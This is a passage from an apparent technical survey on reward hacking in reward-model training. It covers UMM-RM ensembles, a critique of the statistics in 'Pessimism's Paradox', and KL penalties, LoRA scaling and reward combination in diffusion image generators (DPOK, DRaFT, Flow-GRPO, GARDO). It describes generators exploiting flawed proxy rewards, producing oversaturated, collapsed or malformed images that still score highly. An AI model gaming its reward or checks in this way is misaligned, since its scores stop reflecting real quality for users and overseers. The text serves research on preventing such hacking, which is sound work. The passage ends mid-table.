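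**Low-rank ensembles.** Ensemble members can also share one frozen network and differ only in small added matrices. Fine-tuning normally changes every entry of a weight matrix. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original matrix, which stays fixed. At rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, or 0.4% of its roughly 16.8 million entries. This saves a lot of memory, but each member still needs its own pass through the network. According to Fu and Xue, an earlier comparison found low-rank ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles whose members differ only in their final layer. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the members of low-rank ensembles also differ only in their fine-tuning.

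UMM-RM builds the variety of an ensemble into a single network. Fu and Xue copy certain layers of a language model eight times. One copy, the shared expert, processes every token with a fixed weight of 0.75, and a small router sends each token to two, four or six of the other seven. After training the model on preferences, they merge the eight copies into one by a weighted average, so the finished reward model is as fast as an ordinary one. Training takes about two hours, half as long as for the four-member ensemble.

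The UMM-RM experiments trained generators using PPO with β = 0.01, the setting from Coste and colleagues, and used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With UMM-RM, it reached a higher peak and then declined, but ended well above the ordinary model's score. The gold scores for UMM-RM versions with four or six active experts also generally stayed above those for ensembles of four reward models and a three-model version of WARM.

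GPT-4.1 nano then compared the final generators' answers:

| UMM-RM (six active experts) against | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Ensemble, mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

UMM-RM's lead over the mean ensemble is small, and with four active experts it lost to the ensemble, 11.8% to 17.1%. Some of the comparison models were also weak. In separate accuracy tests with the language model Pythia, the ordinary reward model picked the preferred response between 44.6% and 50.8% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

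It is also unclear how much the merging itself protects against hacking. With six active experts, the unmerged network's gold score generally rose throughout training, while the merged network's score peaked higher and then fell. The weight on the shared expert also matters. At 0.1, the proxy score rose late in training as the gold score fell, and at 0.9, the final gold score was the lowest of the four settings tried. The gold model learned from the same human comparisons as the proxies, so it may miss errors that they share.

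### Conservative training before online training

The experiments so far apply the reference penalty while the generator trains on a reward model. Developers often train in two stages instead, first on a fixed set of comparisons and then online, with a reward model scoring new outputs. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a stronger penalty in the first stage makes the second less safe.

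They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model with DPO at three values of β. They then trained each version online on school mathematics problems, with the average score of a low-rank ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the proxy reward. The true reward was the share of correct answers. To measure hacking, they divided each reward by its starting value, subtracted the true reward from the proxy reward, and added up the positive differences over the run.

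| β in the first stage | Cumulative hacking measure | Average disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The proposed mechanism has three steps. First, a strong penalty in DPO concentrates the generator on a narrow range of answers. Second, the reward models disagree more about answers in that range. Third, online training exploits the disagreement, and with few alternatives to explore, the generator more quickly finds answers that the reward models score wrongly.

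Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between β and hacking, with p < 0.05. The correlation rests on three values of β, with one result each and no error bars. Three numbers in random order will be increasing one time in six, so a rank test on three points can't reach p < 0.05. They also fit a curve with three adjustable constants to the same three points and use it to recommend a limit of about 1.08 for β. They acknowledge that such a curve fits exactly by construction.

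The evidence for the mechanism is also weak. The entropy of the generator's output, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings. The proof meant to show that a larger β lowers entropy derives the opposite sign, as expected from the reweighting formula, in which a small β concentrates probability on the top-scoring outputs. The reward models also disagreed more about the most conservative generator's answers than about the least conservative one's, even though the former were slightly closer to their training data.

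The low hacking score at β = 0.31 may be an artefact of how the measure rescales rewards. Sahoo and colleagues state that the difference between the two rescaled rewards was mostly negative, which means that the true reward usually grew more than the proxy relative to its starting value. At the lowest β, the difference reached about −3 million. A difference that large suggests division by a starting value near zero, which could happen if the first evaluation found no correct answers. The rescaled true reward would then be enormous whenever the generator solved a problem, so the difference would be negative and almost no hacking would register.

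Even if the ordering is real, the three runs can't show that conservative training in the first stage caused the hacking in the second, because the strength of the online penalty also depended on β. A fair test would hold the online penalty fixed, vary only the first stage, and repeat each setting with several seeds.

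## Image experiments on the reference penalty

For text, Gao and colleagues found that a reference penalty acts much like early stopping. Image researchers disagree about whether this also holds for diffusion and flow models. Some report that a penalised generator can produce better images at the same reward, while others report that the penalty only delays the decline in image quality.

### The first comparisons

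Fan and colleagues tested the penalty in 2023 with DPOK, the reinforcement learning method that introduced the step-by-step KL bound. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward with a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit", and scored 50 images from each version of the generator. With the penalty, the generator scored high on both ImageReward and Aesthetic Score. Without it, some images had oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes.

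This evidence is thin because it comes from one prompt and the Aesthetic Score did no better than guessing in Hong and colleagues' test of structural flaws. Eight people also rated DPOK's images, but they compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, not training with and without a penalty. On a more varied set of 183 prompts, DPOK raised ImageReward from 0.13 to 0.58 and left the Aesthetic Score almost unchanged (5.31 before, 5.35 after). Those runs used a penalty ten times weaker, and Fan and colleagues report no unpenalised run for comparison.

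The penalty worked less well in supervised fine-tuning, where the generator learns from a fixed set of 20,000 of its earlier images, weighted by reward. Here a forward KL penalty amounts to adding a constant to every weight. If two images have rewards of 0.2 and 2, the better one counts ten times as much, but after adding 2 to both it counts only 1.8 times as much. Adding the constant barely improved the images and tended to lower their ImageReward scores. Penalising the difference between the two networks' predictions reduced oversaturation more, but also lowered the reward more. Fan and colleagues suggest that the penalty does better in online training because it applies there to the new images the generator makes.

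One of their examples shows that a reference penalty can also hinder useful changes. For the prompt "Four roses", Stable Diffusion tended to draw whiskey, because Four Roses is a whiskey brand. Training on ImageReward produced flowers instead and raised the score from −0.52 to 1.12. A reference penalty discourages this correction just as it discourages hacking, since in both cases the generator moves toward images that the reference model rarely makes.

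In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) optimised much harder. Their backpropagation method, DRaFT, raised scores from an aesthetic predictor more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning did. With 45 animal names as prompts, the images first improved and then became near-copies of one another. A generator trained on several rewards at once also tended to add detail when the prompt asked for a simple style.

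Clark and colleagues tried a KL penalty, early stopping and scaling down the learned change to the weights, and they found that scaling worked best. DRaFT trains only a low-rank (LoRA) addition to the original weights, so after training they could multiply this addition by a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0 gives the original generator, 1 gives the fully trained one, and values in between blend the two smoothly. Unlike β, this number can be changed without retraining.

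### Why a better reward doesn't prevent collapse

Clark and colleagues attributed the collapse to deficiencies in existing rewards. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that it follows from the objective. They prove that, for any reward model and any training method, average reward is highest when the generator produces only the top-scoring image for each prompt.

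It also explains why one of DRaFT's remedies failed. Clark and colleagues had randomly switched off more than 95% of the reward model's connections during training, so that the generator never faced quite the same reward model twice. But with $u$ as the random choice of connections,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\,\mathbb{E}_u[r_u(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[\bar r(x)], \qquad \bar r(x) = \mathbb{E}_u[r_u(x)].$$

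The generator is therefore still maximising one fixed reward, $\bar r$, and collapses onto its highest-scoring image.

Jena and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking, but it does harm only if people value variety, which a score given to one image at a time can't measure.

The proof has an exception when many images tie for the highest score, because any mixture of them is then optimal. Ties are rare with PickScore, which can take any value, but common when the reward is a check such as whether a picture contains four giraffes. Such a reward doesn't force the generator to collapse, but it doesn't protect image quality either, because an ugly picture of four giraffes still gets the highest score.

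A KL penalty keeps equally scored images in the same proportions as in the reference model, because the reweighting formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose a reference model draws rich scenes 90% of the time and plain ones 10%, and that 20% of the rich scenes and 60% of the plain ones pass the check. A generator that keeps only the reference model's images that pass gets a perfect score with 25% plain scenes, at a KL divergence of 1.4 nats. A generator that draws only plain scenes that pass also gets a perfect score, but its divergence is at least 2.8 nats. The penalty favours the first generator, so in principle it can reduce hacking without lowering the reward.

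### Three ways of staying close

Jena and colleagues compared the KL penalty with LoRA scaling and a method of their own. They applied DRaFT to two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL, using two rewards, PickScore and HPSv2.

The KL penalty was awkward to tune. The experiments covered eight strengths from 0.1 to 50, and each needed a separate four-hour run on eight GPUs. SDXL made good images at a strength of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4, the smaller generator, broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1. A developer therefore can't simply copy a setting from another generator.

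LoRA scaling needs only one training run. Jena and colleagues show that it also corresponds to a penalty, this time on the network's weights. Write $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta^* = \theta_0 + \theta_{\text{LoRA}}$ for the trained ones. Near $\theta^*$, the training loss is roughly a quadratic function with some curvature $H$. Adding a penalty of strength $a$ that has the same curvature but is centred on $\theta_0$ gives

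$$(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta^*) + a\,(\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_0),$$

which is smallest at

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{1+a}\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}.$$

Halving the LoRA weights thus corresponds to $a = 1$. The argument depends on the quadratic approximation holding all the way back to the original weights, which is doubtful after long reward training.

Their own method, Annealed Importance Guidance, also works after training. It blends the two networks' predictions at each denoising step,

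$$\gamma(t)\,f_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t) + \big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,f_\theta(x_t,t),$$

where $\gamma$ falls from 1 at the first step to 0 at the last. The original network therefore controls the start and the trained network the finish. The reasoning is that early steps determine which of many possible pictures emerges, while late steps add detail. A KL penalty and LoRA scaling hold back every step, including the late ones where a change of style may be exactly what people want.

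To measure variety, they generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts. One of their metrics compares only how widely two sets of images spread in the feature space of an image classifier. If the original images have variances of 4 and 1 along their two main directions and the new ones have 1 and 0.25, the distance is $(4-1)^2 + (1-0.25)^2 \approx 9.6$. If the new images move to a different part of the feature space but keep the same spread, the distance is zero. The metric therefore doesn't penalise a change of style, whether or not the change is wanted.

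Their method gave the best trade-off between reward and variety for both generators and both rewards, although its lead was smaller with HPSv2. Of the other two methods, LoRA scaling tended to beat the KL penalty with PickScore but lose to it with HPSv2.

The comparison may understate what a KL penalty can do. Jena and colleagues computed gradients only through the last denoising step, for both the penalty and the reward, because this version of DRaFT trains most stably and earns high rewards. If early steps determine variety, the penalty could affect it only indirectly, through the weights that all steps share. In a user study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred the new method's images to those from DRaFT without any restraint, for both diversity and quality, but the study didn't compare the three remedies with one another.

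Annealed guidance is also limited by its assumption that any picture the original network begins can become a high-scoring one if the later steps are changed. Jena and colleagues consider this reasonable for style but not necessarily for the number or position of objects, and they saw little improvement in how well images matched their prompts. For example, if the original network has already laid out three giraffes, the trained network may be unable to add a fourth.

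### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

The most detailed numbers come from Liu and colleagues, who used Flow-GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks. In the composition task, an object detector checked the number, colour and position of objects and gave partial credit for near misses, such as 0.75 for three giraffes instead of four. In the text task, the reward was one minus the share of characters that would need correcting on the generated sign. The preference task used PickScore as the reward. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.04 for the first two tasks and 0.01 for the third.

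The table gives each generator's score on its own task, followed by four held-out metrics on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts.

| Training | Task score | Aesthetic Score | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 / 0.59 / 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| Composition, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| Composition, penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
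| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text, penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| Preference, no penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| Preference, penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

(The first row lists the untrained generator's scores on composition, text and preference in that order.)

Training without the penalty on the composition and text tasks lowered all four held-out metrics. DeQA, which measures blur, distortion and similar defects, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 after composition training. With the penalty it stayed at 4.01, and the task score was just as high. The DrawBench prompts used for this evaluation were not part of the training, so the unpenalised generator had become worse at ordinary requests while learning to count and place objects.

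On the preference task, all four metrics rose with or without the penalty, even though the unpenalised generator had collapsed into a single style. None of the metrics measures variety, so sample images are the only evidence for the collapse and for the penalty's success in preventing it.

This pattern fits the argument about ties. Very different images can get the maximum score for composition or text, so these rewards don't stop quality from falling, but they also don't push the model toward a single image. PickScore tracks quality to some extent but always scores one image above the rest.

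At least some of the improvement in composition was real. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with different kinds of objects, the trained generator's score for object placement rose from 0.285 to 0.545. However, the penalty made training take longer, and the generator still produced hacked images for some prompts. Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, because a penalised generator can reach the same reward as an unpenalised one and keep its image quality.

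### Does the penalty only delay the damage?

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, reach the opposite conclusion. They trained generators using PPO with a critic, a second network that predicts the finished image's reward from a half-finished version. With preference rewards, the generators settled into recurring styles and colours. With the composition check, hacking was usually more severe and could begin very early, with backgrounds becoming simpler or vanishing. A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but at similar rewards, hacking looked much the same with or without the penalty. They therefore argue that the penalty mainly changes how quickly hacking develops.

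In Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO experiments, the penalised runs trained for longer than the unpenalised ones and ended with almost equal task scores. Liu and colleagues therefore compared runs at roughly equal reward, as Liang and colleagues did, rather than after equal training time, so the two studies do conflict.

Part of the explanation may be that the composition score has a ceiling. An unpenalised run could reach 0.95 while its images were still good, then lose quality with further training while the score stayed the same. The final scores would match even though the run had continued far past the point where stopping would have helped. Liu and colleagues cite their learning curves as evidence against early stopping, but the final scores alone can't show whether it would have helped.

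The reference models also differed in quality. Image generators normally use classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that exaggerates the prompt's influence on each denoising step. Liang and colleagues switched it off, and their untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored only 0.20 on composition, compared with 0.63 in the Flow-GRPO experiments. Staying close to a worse generator protects quality less. The trained model must also move further from a worse reference to score well. By the reweighting formula, a perfect score requires a KL divergence of at least 1.6 nats from a model that passes 20% of the time, and at least 0.5 nats from one that passes 63%.

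The strength of the penalty could matter too. Liu and colleagues tuned β until the divergence stayed small and nearly constant. Liang and colleagues report only that the hacking was qualitatively similar, without giving the strength they used or any measurements for this comparison. Their evidence is therefore weaker than the Flow-GRPO table, though a person looking at images may notice missing backgrounds that automatic metrics do not detect.

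For preference rewards, theory gives some support to the idea that the penalty only delays collapse. GRPO measures reward in standard deviations, and at β = 0.01 the reweighting formula multiplies an image's odds by $e^{100}$ for each standard deviation of extra reward. An ideal optimiser would therefore collapse almost as completely as it would without a penalty. But a real network can't reweight images one at a time. To raise the reward, it has to shift its predictions for many noisy images at once, which may cause far more divergence than the formula assumes. The variety that Flow-GRPO preserved on PickScore may therefore depend on the network and the length of the run.

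Gao and colleagues' test for language models, which compares curves of true reward against divergence for different values of β, would help here. For images, quality and variety could also be plotted against the proxy reward. If all the runs followed the same curves, the penalty would only delay reward hacking. The Flow-GRPO table and the argument about ties suggest that the curves would separate for composition and text rendering, but this is much less certain for preference rewards.

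Liang and colleagues had more success with a second reward. When they added HPS, a preference score, to the composition check, the generator kept the requested objects and drew richer scenes around them. The added reward delayed the hacking and made it milder, but shortcuts could still take over after enough training, and Liang and colleagues also recommend early stopping.

Some of this delay may again come from slower optimisation. In a run that gave equal weight to the composition check, HPS and a measure of how well the image matches its prompt, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.92 on composition after 300 rounds, compared with 0.98 when trained on composition alone. HPS likewise reached 0.31 instead of 0.36.

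### Moving the reference, or limiting each update

A fixed reference model becomes a burden when the generator has good reasons to leave it. One response is to let the reference follow, by replacing it from time to time with the current generator. This makes further progress cheap, but the old restraint is lost. If each round trains to the optimum at strength β before the reference moves, the reweighting factors multiply, and after $k$ rounds the generator is

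$$\pi_k(x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{k\,r(x)/\beta}.$$

A single run with the original reference and a penalty of only β/k gives the same result. In the earlier example of a flawed image that the reward model overrates by 5 points, one round at β = 1 raises the image's share from 0.1% to 13%, and a second round raises it to 96%.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* uses a moving reference and avoids calculating the normalising total $Z$. Rearranging the reweighting formula gives $r(x) = \beta \log(\pi^*(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)) + \beta \log Z$. Because $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every image of a given prompt, subtracting the average over a group of those images from both sides removes it. The generator can then learn to match differences in reward directly.

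Developers can also keep the penalty weak while the generator learns the basics and strengthen it later. This saves training time but requires a rule for when to strengthen the penalty, and a rule based on the proxy reward can't distinguish improvement from hacking. GARDO, discussed in the next section, penalises only selected samples.

Other methods limit how much each update can change the generator. GRPO does this through the ratio between an image's new and old probability at each denoising step: once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, the update gains nothing by pushing it further. For Gaussian steps, this is an unreliable gauge. If an update moves the centre of a step by $m$ standard deviations of its noise, the logarithm of the ratio for an image drawn before the update is

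$$\log \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}} = m z - \frac{m^2}{2},$$

where $z$ is a standard normal random number. The average is $-m^2/2$, so the typical ratio is below 1. The random term is usually much larger: for $m = 0.1$, the average is −0.005 but the standard deviation is 0.1.

*GRPO-Guard* (2025) identifies this downward shift as a cause of overoptimisation. The ratios tend to be too low, so the upper limit often fails to restrain updates toward high-scoring images. The method recentres the ratios and evens out the influence of different denoising steps. According to the paper, this can reduce overoptimisation without holding the generator as close to its starting point as a strong KL penalty does. *Flow-DPPO* instead limits the divergence of each step. For Gaussian steps, this divergence is exactly $m^2/2$ and doesn't depend on which image the sampler drew.

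Limits of this kind can't replace a reference penalty if they measure distance from the previous version of the generator. Suppose each update can move a step by at most 0.0001 nats. After 100 updates of that size in the same direction, the step's centre has moved 100 times as far as after one. The divergence grows with the square of the distance, so it has reached 1 nat. The limit makes training steadier and slower, but a flawed reward can still move the generator any distance from the reference.

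### Constraining the noise or the images

Some methods leave the network unchanged and steer each image during generation by searching for input noise that leads to a high reward. This avoids training but makes generation require more computation. Jena and colleagues estimate that one such method, DOODL, would need about 775 GPU-hours to generate images for a benchmark of about 1,600 prompts, compared with under half an hour for annealed guidance.

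A search over noise can also hack the reward, so designers of such methods try to keep the noise realistic. ReNO, which works with one-step generators, penalises noise whose size (the square root of the sum of squares) would be unusual for a random draw. For Stable Diffusion's usual 16,384 noise values, a random draw almost always has a size between 126 and 130. But this penalty can miss unrealistic noise, such as a list of 16,384 ones, which has a size of exactly 128.

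*MIRA* (2025) reports that images can drift away from the prompt and from the generator's usual output even when the noise stays within its limits. It applies the penalty to the images instead of the noise, using the frozen generator's predictions to approximate the images' KL divergence from the generator's usual output.

This is consistent with a basic property of KL divergence. When a fixed network turns noise into images, the images can't diverge further from their usual distribution than the noise does from its own. But these methods check each noise sample separately, not the distribution of the samples they choose. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 noise samples for a prompt and keeps the one that gives the highest reward. Each chosen sample is an ordinary random draw and would pass almost any test of realism, yet the distribution of the chosen images can diverge from the original by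 as much as 5.9 nats.

MIRA steers generation without training the network, so its results don't carry over directly to reward training. In reward training, the DPOK bound ensures that a small total KL divergence over all the steps keeps the finished images close to the reference model's. But a small divergence doesn't guarantee good images, and one video experiment in a later section failed while its KL divergence was stable.

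## Image experiments on combining reward models

In image experiments, an "ensemble" may combine several estimates of one quality, such as how well a picture matches its prompt, or add scores for different goals, such as an attractive picture and the right number of objects. The theory of averaging covers only the first kind.

If an aesthetic model overrates oversaturated pictures by one point, averaging it with a second aesthetic model that lacks this flaw cuts the excess to half a point, while a picture that both models correctly score one point higher keeps its full point. Averaging the flawed model with an object detector also cuts the excess to half a point, but it halves the credit for real beauty too, because the detector's score depends on neither. Oversaturation therefore raises the score as much, relative to making a better picture, as it did under the flawed model alone.

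Summing scores can still reduce hacking, because exploiting one score may lower another. In Liang and colleagues' runs, for example, adding HPS to the composition check led to richer scenes around the requested objects. But the sum protects only against flaws that at least one score penalises, and only if that score has enough weight.

### Two estimates of the same quality

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, ran an early test of averaging in the strict sense. They combined ImageReward and PickScore, which both predict human preferences but differ in architecture and training data. The two models also use different scales, so their method, TextNorm, first converts each score to a number between 0 and 1:

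$$r^X(x_0,y) = \frac{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau}}{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{r(x_j,y)/\tau}}.$$

Here $y$ is the image, $x_0$ is its prompt, and $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are contrasting prompts with similar wording but a different meaning, such as "three dogs" instead of "two dogs". Simple rules or a language model can generate them. The result is close to 1 if the image fits its own prompt much better than the contrasting prompts, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly a given difference in fit affects the result.

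In one example, ImageReward gave a picture 0.38 for the prompt "a deer and an orange" but 1.10 for "a deer", a sign that the orange may be missing. Another picture scored 1.75 for the full prompt and at most 1.45 for any of four alternative prompts. With these four alternatives and $\tau = 1$, the normalised score for the full prompt is 0.20 for the first picture and 0.36 for the second.

Kim and colleagues then combined the two normalised scores, either by taking their mean or by subtracting a multiple of their variance from the mean. For two scores, the variance is the square of half their difference. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.09.

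The researchers tested the combined score on 27,500 generated images, 50 for each of 550 prompts. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and by majority vote 42% of the images did. The researchers measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching image scores higher than a randomly chosen mismatched one.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PickScore alone | 0.764 |
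| PickScore, normalised over random prompts | 0.641 |
| PickScore, normalised over contrasting prompts | 0.780 |
| PickScore and ImageReward, both normalised and combined | 0.822 |

Adding the second reward model helped more than normalising the first. However, the ablation didn't test the two models combined without normalisation, so it's unclear whether a plain average would have done as well. The comparison also somewhat favours the ensemble, because Kim and colleagues tuned its temperature and variance weight on the same benchmark, and used the mean for one group of prompts and the variance penalty for the other two.

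The TextNorm study also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the combined score and compared the results with generators trained on ImageReward or PickScore alone. Three annotators judged 60 sets of images from 30 prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, the TextNorm generator got about twice as many wins as its rivals for matching the prompt, with similar image quality. After reinforcement learning, its lead on matching the prompt was larger, but its image quality was lower.

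Kim and colleagues suspect that quality suffered because TextNorm's settings were based on annotators' judgements, which were mainly about whether images matched the prompts. Another possible explanation lies in TextNorm's formula. If a reward model adds an amount $g(y)$ to an image's score regardless of the prompt, the factor $e^{g(y)/\tau}$ appears in every term and cancels. TextNorm therefore removes general biases, such as one toward oversaturated pictures, but it also removes credit for better drawing. Training on this score doesn't protect aspects of quality that don't affect how well an image matches its prompt.

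### Adding a reward for something else

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, the sum of those two, and ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to check images against prompts.

Training on a single reward mostly improved scores of that reward's type. Training on the detector or ORM lowered the aesthetic and preference scores. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic scores but made the pictures match their prompts less well, and its metrics began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures remained oversaturated, and Hong and colleagues found that training still favoured HPS over the detector.

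GPT-4o graded the realism of pictures from the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge. The generator scored 0.547 before training with the reward models. Training on HPS alone lowered the score to 0.475 and training on the detector alone lowered it to 0.517, but training on both raised it to 0.570.

Different goals can also conflict. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator for 400 steps on CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. The CLIP score rose by 7.3%, but HPS fell by 2.8% and another preference score by 4.4%. When such scores are combined in a weighted sum, the weights determine how much of one goal a generator can profitably give up for another, a choice that doesn't arise when averaging two estimates of the same quality.

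### A flaw that no score penalises

Malformed limbs and objects appeared even under the combined reward. Hong and colleagues' test on 202 pairs of sound and flawed images explains why.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Sound image higher | Flawed image higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 42% | 84 | 118 | 0 |
| HPS | 53% | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| ORM | 56% | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| Grounding DINO | 58% | 46 | 13 | 143 |
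| ImageReward | 68% | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| ArtifactReward | 80% | 161 | 39 | 2 |

HPS did no better than chance. Grounding DINO usually gave both images the same score, but it was right in 46 of the 59 pairs where its scores differed. When a generator trains on the sum of the two, most of the sum's response to structure therefore comes from HPS and is close to random, and adding more models that are also insensitive to structure wouldn't help.

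Hong and colleagues designed ArtifactReward, in the last row, to cover the blind spot. It prompts an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to answer whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An automatic procedure improves the question using about 200 labelled images, rather than retraining the model. In each round, a language model examines images that were misjudged with the current question and proposes new wordings, and the procedure keeps the best ones. One optimised question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. If any of the images used to tune the question also appear in the 202 pairs, the accuracy of 80% is too optimistic.

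Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each training reward. The table gives GPT-4o's grades on WISE for the smaller, 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro. T2I-R1 is an earlier method that combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a visual question-answering model.

| Training reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics | Aesthetics with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.38 | – |
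| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| T2I-R1 (four rewards) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Realism rose in every case. Training with Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward also produced more realistic images than T2I-R1 did with four rewards, so what the reward models can detect seems to matter more than how many there are. When the reward included HPS, the aesthetics grade fell, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

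The gains were much smaller on a second benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned language models as judges. When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to HPS alone, the perceived-quality score rose from 0.424 to 0.446, but adding it to HPS and Grounding DINO raised the score only from 0.448 to 0.449. This is possibly because GPT-4o and ArtifactReward are both general vision-language models and may detect or miss the same defects. ArtifactReward also becomes part of the proxy reward, so a generator can learn to exploit its errors too.

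### Other reward models as a warning system

Developers can use additional scores to decide where a reference penalty is necessary, instead of adding them to the reward. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) train on a single proxy reward and compare it with two auxiliary models, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. They argue that penalising every image also slows real improvement, and that only images with a falsely high reward need the penalty.

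To find such images, they compute a win rate $w$ for each score, which is the share of the images in a batch that the image beats on that score. The uncertainty of image $i$ is

$$U(x^i) = w\big(\tilde R(x^i)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K} w\big(\hat R_n(x^i)\big),$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward and the $\hat R_n$ are the $K = 2$ auxiliary models. Suppose a picture beats 90% of the batch on the proxy reward, but only 20% on Aesthetic Score and 30% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. Unlike a variance, this measure has a sign: a picture that only the auxiliary models like gets a negative value and avoids the penalty. The use of ranks also makes the different scales irrelevant.

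GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest uncertainty, initially the top 10%. These images keep their reward, so training still makes one more likely if it scores above average on the proxy. The penalty only limits changes to the denoising steps that produced it.

He and colleagues describe this uncertainty as a measure of how far to trust the reward, like disagreement in an ensemble. But their proxies are GenEval (the composition check from the Flow-GRPO experiments) and a test of whether the text in an image is correct. A sign can be spelled correctly and still be ugly, without either the text score or the aesthetic score being wrong. GARDO's gate therefore detects damage to qualities that the proxy ignores more than it detects errors in the proxy. This is clearest when many images have the same proxy score, because the gate then selects the ones that Aesthetic Score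 and ImageReward rank lowest.

The share of penalised images can change during training. It grows by a tenth when the batch's average uncertainty exceeds every value from the last 20 rounds, and shrinks by a tenth when the average is below all of them. As published, this rule can't detect hacking from the average uncertainty, and it would tend to relax the penalty as more images reach a perfect score. Without ties, every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate in a batch is always just under one half, however bad the images are. The average uncertainty is therefore about zero, and it becomes more negative as the proxy produces more ties. In practice, the share of penalised images stayed near 10%.

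GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the KL divergence passes 0.0001, or after 100 steps at the latest. This happens at least about 20 times over 2,000 steps. For the reason given in the previous section, a penalty with a moving reference does little to limit the total distance from the original generator.

The last component is a diversity term. For each image, GARDO finds the most similar other image for the same prompt, using features from the vision model DINOv3, and computes their cosine distance $d_i$. If the image's advantage is positive, GARDO multiplies it by $d_i$, so a good image that closely resembles another gets only a small advantage. Negative advantages are unchanged, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual. Unlike an average of reward models, this term depends on the whole group of images, so it can counteract collapse.

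### How well GARDO works

He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. The other columns in the table show scores on separate prompts. HPSv3 is a later version of HPS.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 15.6 |
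| Uniform penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.5 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without diversity term, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.1 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 19.98 |
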